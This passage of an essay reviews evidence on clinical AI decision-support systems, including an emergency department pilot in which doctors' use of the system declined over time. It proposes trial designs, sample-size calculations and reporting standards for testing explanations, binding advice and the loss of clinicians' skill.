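*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), a pilot study in Nature Medicine, found a steeper decline in doctors' use of AI advice in a hospital emergency department. Doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED, a system built on several language models, while those in a parallel unit worked as usual. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, although reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate.

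Use also fell during each shift, with the odds that a doctor would open the system dropping by 28% for every additional hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for only about a fifth of them four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also have become busier or received different patients later in the shift. Fatigue within a shift doesn't explain the decline from week to week, which may have come from fading novelty or a growing impression that the system didn't help.

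Among the study's 1,138 patients, the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes faster in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance. Low use would hide much of any benefit. If opening the system shortened a patient's stay by 20 minutes, and doctors opened it for half of their patients, the average stay would fall by only 10 minutes. The researchers compared whole units without randomly assigning patients, so other differences between the units could also have hidden or created an effect.

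How much the decline matters depends on which patients doctors still used the system for. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when they needed a radiology consultation, which suggests that they saved it for particular problems. Patients lost little if those were the cases where advice helps most. But if doctors stopped mainly because they were tired, patients seen late in a shift went without the advice when a second opinion might have been most useful.

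## Which deployment studies would settle the question

By November 2023, researchers had published at least 86 randomised trials in which clinical teams used modern AI to manage patients. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) counted a favourable main result in 70 of them (81%). But every trial compared AI with a clinician, with routine care or with clinicians working unaided, so none of them can show how much weight an opaque output deserves.

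### What researchers have measured so far

In 46 of the 86 trials (54%), the main outcome was diagnostic, such as how many polyps doctors found. Only 15 trials (17%) used patients' symptoms or behaviour as the main outcome. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 trials (63%) took place at a single centre. Thirty-seven trials were in gastroenterology, and four research groups ran 24 of those.

The 81% probably overstates how often AI helps. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review that could readily identify only nine of 627 registered AI trials as published. Some of the others were still running, but researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

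The success rate has stayed high in newer reviews. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) found 54 randomised trials, 40 of which (74%) favoured AI. Results were less consistent among the 15 trials of prediction and decision-support systems, the kind that advise doctors. Single-site trials may be becoming less common, at least in cardiology, where Ong and colleagues found that 18 of 31 trials (58%) ran at several sites.

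The results are worse for outcomes that patients would notice. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies published by the end of 2025, six of them randomised. Only two trials measured such outcomes. Neither showed a benefit, and one measure of physical function favoured usual care.

Researchers also report harms inconsistently. *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* (Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek, 2024) reviewed 18 randomised trials and one cohort study. Twelve of the 19 reported a benefit to patients, but only eight documented adverse events. None of the eight found an increase, which is weak reassurance because the median study had 243 patients. Even if all 243 had received AI-assisted care and none had been harmed, the true rate of harm could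 be as high as one in 80.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety checks relied mainly on self-reported side effects and technical malfunctions. Neither would reveal that a doctor missed a diagnosis because working software gave her the wrong answer.

### Why comparing AI with no AI leaves the dispute open

One trial in Ong and colleagues' review, by Kelshiker and colleagues (2026), covered more than 1.5 million patients in the United Kingdom. The trial tested a programme that trained clinicians to use AI stethoscopes and introduced the devices into routine care. The programme did not significantly change the rate of new heart failure diagnoses (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

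Both sides could accept this result. Someone who thinks measured accuracy should set the weight could say that clinicians used the stethoscopes too little, while someone who thinks opacity matters could say that they were right to hesitate, or that they would have used a system they understood. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a disappointing trial may mean only that the tool delivers its help badly.

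Even a successful trial doesn't show how much weight doctors should give an AI's advice. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients without AI and 17 with it. The second figure might have been 15 if doctors had followed the advice more often, or 19 if they had followed it every time. Researchers have to vary how much weight doctors give the advice to find the right amount, and they have to vary how much of the reasoning doctors can see, while keeping the advice equally accurate, to find out whether opacity matters.

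### The same advice with and without reasons

Researchers could randomly assign doctors in a clinic to see either an algorithm's output alone or the same output with an explanation, then record each doctor's first opinion and final decision, and the eventual diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues varied explanations in this way, but used written cases.

If Lim and colleagues are right, doctors who see explanations will reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones. If measured accuracy is all that matters, explanations should not improve decisions once doctors know the error rates. Explanations could also make doctors accept more outputs, whether right or wrong. To detect this, researchers could show a third group heat maps taken from other patients with the same predicted diagnosis. If these maps worked as well as the genuine ones, the genuine maps would be persuading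 doctors without informing them.

Such a trial needs about 166 wrong outputs in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of them that doctors reject. That requires about 1,700 patients per group if the system errs on 10% of patients, and about 7,200 if it errs on 2.3%, as the lung pathology system did.

Planting errors would reduce these numbers, but researchers can't give doctors false advice about patients they are about to treat. The Nigerian study suggests a way around this, because a physician examined each patient separately and provided the treatment. Under the same arrangement, researchers could give health workers some deliberately wrong advice, provided the workers had agreed beforehand and no plan based on it reached a patient.

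A study that adds explanations to a black box tests only post-hoc explanations. Rudin, like Hatherley and colleagues, prefers interpretable models, and testing that position requires comparing a black box with an interpretable model built for the same task. The two models may differ in accuracy, so researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes as well as how often doctors followed each model.

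### Optional, default and binding advice

A trial could test how much weight a system should carry by giving every group the same system but a different rule for using it. In one group, doctors would see the recommendation and could ignore it. In another, the software would enter the recommended treatment as a draft order, which doctors could change if they gave a reason. In a third, the recommendation would stand whenever the system's confidence exceeded a set value, unless the patient refused or a second doctor agreed to override it. Involving a second doctor would also help the trial comply with the override rule in the EU's AI Act.

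If London is right, patients should do better as the rule becomes stricter, at least where testing has shown the system is more accurate than the doctors. If Pozzi and colleagues are right, the binding rule will do harm when the doctor has information the system lacks, such as a patient's fear of bleeding. Researchers could add another group to test Kempt and Nagel's rule, which requires doctors to consult a colleague when the system's conclusion contradicts theirs.

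Studies that compare several confidence cut-offs would come closest to measuring how much weight an algorithm should carry. If making the algorithm's advice binding helped patients at a 95% cut-off but harmed them at an 80% cut-off, the best cut-off for that system and task would probably be above 80%.

In a trial that randomises every patient, most would add little information, because doctor and system would agree about them. Researchers could instead ask the doctor to commit to a plan, then randomise only the patients on whom the system disagrees, to either the doctor's plan or the system's. If the two disagree about one patient in ten, the effect among those patients is ten times the average effect across all patients. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so this trial could randomise about a hundredth as many, if treatment fails at similar rates among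 those patients and patients overall. Researchers would have to see ten patients to find each disagreement, so they would need to see about a tenth as many patients as in the full trial.

Patients could reasonably consent to this only if nobody knew whose plan was better and a mistake was easy to correct. The antibiotic for the woman with the cough might meet both conditions, but withdrawing a ventilator would not.

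Deployment studies should separately compare showing doctors the system's advice before and after they commit to a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel would expect doctors who commit first to catch more of the system's errors. Everett and colleagues' results slightly favoured showing the advice first, but their study used written cases and did not deliberately include wrong advice. A clinic trial should therefore report results separately for right and wrong advice. It should also record how long each order takes, since the safer one may be too slow for a crowded clinic.

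### Silent running and staggered introduction

Before any of these trials, a hospital can run the system silently, recording its outputs without showing them to anyone. This gives the hospital local error rates and an estimate of how often doctors and the system would disagree. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that researchers also record the hidden outputs for the comparison group during a trial. The researchers can then identify the patients in each group for whom the system was wrong, and measure the harm from wrong advice by comparing how often doctors make mistakes with and without it.

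A health system that plans to introduce an algorithm at all its hospitals can still test it by comparing the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. Escobar and colleagues (2020) did this during a staggered introduction at 19 American hospitals. The algorithm scored patients every hour, and nurses working remotely reviewed the scores. Among patients whose scores reached the alert threshold, adjusted 30-day mortality was 16% lower at hospitals with the system than at those without it (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). But the hospitals did not start in random order, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

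A stepped-wedge trial removes much of this doubt by choosing the starting dates at random. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned trial of this kind at four hospitals. An independent safety board will review adverse events, and doctors who suspect harm when they discuss deaths at the hospitals' regular conferences can contact the board's chair directly.

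The protocol describes the risk as minimal because the software adds a safety measure "without altering usual care". But an alert can prevent deaths only by changing what staff do. As in the Taiwanese trial, this change could draw attention away from other patients, so the safety board should also monitor their mortality.

A staggered introduction, in which hospitals start using the system at different times, mainly shows whether the system helps. To also study the effects of opacity or of how much weight doctors give the system's output, researchers could randomly assign doctors at each hospital to different explanations of the output or different rules for using it when the hospital joins the study.

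### Skill over months and years

Doctors' responses to a system can change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 had dealt with such changes. They define four effects. To illustrate them with invented figures, suppose that after six months, doctors who have never had a system make the right decision for 70% of patients. The figure is 78% for doctors who first receive it that day, 75% for those who have used it throughout, and 66% for those who had used it until then but lose it that day.

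- The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 78 − 70 = 8 points.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes with continued use, 75 − 78 = −3 points.
- The global effect is the difference between always and never having the system, 75 − 70 = 5 points. It is the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect is the difference when doctors work without the system after months of use, 66 − 70 = −4 points.

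A conventional trial would measure the five-point gain but not the loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", which randomly assigns each doctor to always have the system, never have it, start using it on a certain date or stop using it on a certain date. The doctors who stop would provide the comparison that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. If they found fewer adenomas than doctors who had never used the system, hospitals would have good reason to schedule regular practice without it.

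The design requires more doctors than a simple comparison to estimate the global effect equally well. It also assumes that doctors don't influence one another, which is doubtful on a shared ward, and that the algorithm stays the same, although companies often update language models. A study lasting several years would probably have to freeze one version or treat each update as a new starting point.

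### How many patients it would take

Suppose a tool reduces treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, which is one failure in ten. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of patients they need in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002², or about 73,000 per group and 146,000 in total.

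Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the Kenyan trial, gave a similar figure. That trial did not establish a benefit to patients, and he said that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*. Split evenly between two groups, a trial of that size could detect a fall of about two failures per 1,000 if patients' outcomes were independent. If Mateen's figure already allows for the similarity between patients of the same clinician, it assumes a larger effect.

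This similarity, called clustering, can greatly increase the sample a trial needs. If each clinician sees m patients and differences between clinicians account for a share ρ of the variation in outcomes, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 94 patients per clinician, roughly the Kenyan number, and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.93, and the trial would need about 282,000 patients and 3,000 clinicians. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians. Following more of their patients would not be enough, because with about 50 clinicians per group and the same ρ, even an unlimited number of patients would provide only as much information as 5,000 independent patients per group.

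The effect that researchers hope to detect matters even more:

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per group, before clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Failed treatment | 2.0% to 1.9% | 300,000 |
| Failed treatment | 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 |
| Failed treatment | 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Failed treatment, sicker patients | 20% to 18% | 6,000 |
| Treatment error in the notes | 57% to 49.6% | 700 |

The first row is the most relevant to the dispute about opacity. Adding an explanation to advice will probably change outcomes less than introducing the advice did, and detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times the size. Kelshiker and colleagues' trial shows that very large trials are possible, but researchers comparing explanations or rules would do better to study sicker patients or choose a more common outcome.

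### When an intermediate outcome is good enough

A study that counts errors in notes needs about a hundredth as many patients as one that counts failed treatments, but the error count can fall just because the notes are fuller. A better intermediate outcome is whether the patient received the right treatment, as judged by someone who has examined her and doesn't know which study group she is in.

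Detection rates can also mislead. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most. Counting advanced adenomas would be a fairer test, but it would require more patients because these growths are rarer. Researchers who measure how quickly sepsis patients get antibiotics should also count the unnecessary antibiotics that doctors prescribe because of alerts.

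An increase in diagnoses can sometimes be a fair substitute for better health as a study outcome. In a 2021 trial that Jain and colleagues include, an algorithm that read heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. Whether the additional patients benefited depends on how closely they resembled the people in treatment trials.

Intermediate outcomes are most useful for comparing two ways of presenting the same advice. Wang and Baiocchi assume that assistance affects a patient only through the doctor's decision. If that is true and doctors treat each patient the same way with and without an explanation, the explanation can't change health outcomes, so researchers don't need to follow 300,000 patients to confirm it.

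Chan's point about patients keeping to their treatment is an exception, because an explanation that helps them do so could improve their health without changing the prescription. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether patients took their medicine.

### What trial reports leave out

These designs produce useful results only if researchers report how clinicians used the advice. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, reports should include the version of the algorithm, how its outputs contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors or a reason for not doing one. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 trial reports against it. Only 17 (23%) fully covered the item on the version and 27 (36%) the item on errors. Ko and colleagues counted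 an item only if a report covered every part of it, so some of the other reports contained partial information.

Without an error analysis, readers can't tell whether clinicians rejected wrong advice or never received any. Hospitals also need the version to know whether the product on sale is the one researchers tested. Ko and colleagues add that CONSORT-AI doesn't cover a language model's standing instructions, although changing them can change its advice.

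DECIDE-AI, a separate guideline with 17 items, covers the small clinical studies that come before large trials. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) lists the system's configuration and any changes researchers made during the study among those items. Such changes belong in early studies, because a team that rewrites its alerts halfway through a large trial can no longer tell which version worked. To help settle how much weight algorithms should carry, both kinds of study should also report how often doctors changed their answers after right and wrong advice.

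### Questions no trial can answer

If a trial found that binding advice prevented two failed treatments per 1,000 patients compared with optional advice, a hospital would still have to decide whether this justified taking the decision away from doctors. Some patients might accept the extra risk to have their doctor decide. A trial can measure how many would, but it can't determine whether the hospital should put their preference ahead of other patients' interest in fewer failures.

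Researchers also make a value judgement when they decide how much each kind of error counts. If they give a missed infection and an unnecessary antibiotic equal weight, a cautious system may look worse than one that rarely raises an alarm. Giving the missed infection four times the weight, as in the cough case, could reverse the ranking with the same data. If researchers publish the two kinds of error separately, readers can apply their own weights.

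A trial also can't settle Chan's claim about dignity, because a doctor might owe her patient reasons for his treatment even if he doesn't miss them, just as she owes him the truth about a mistake he would never have noticed.

A trial or simulation could estimate how many more patients would survive if an opaque formula replaced a readable one for allocating donor livers, but it could not determine how many additional survivors would justify telling a patient who lost her place on the list that nobody can explain why.
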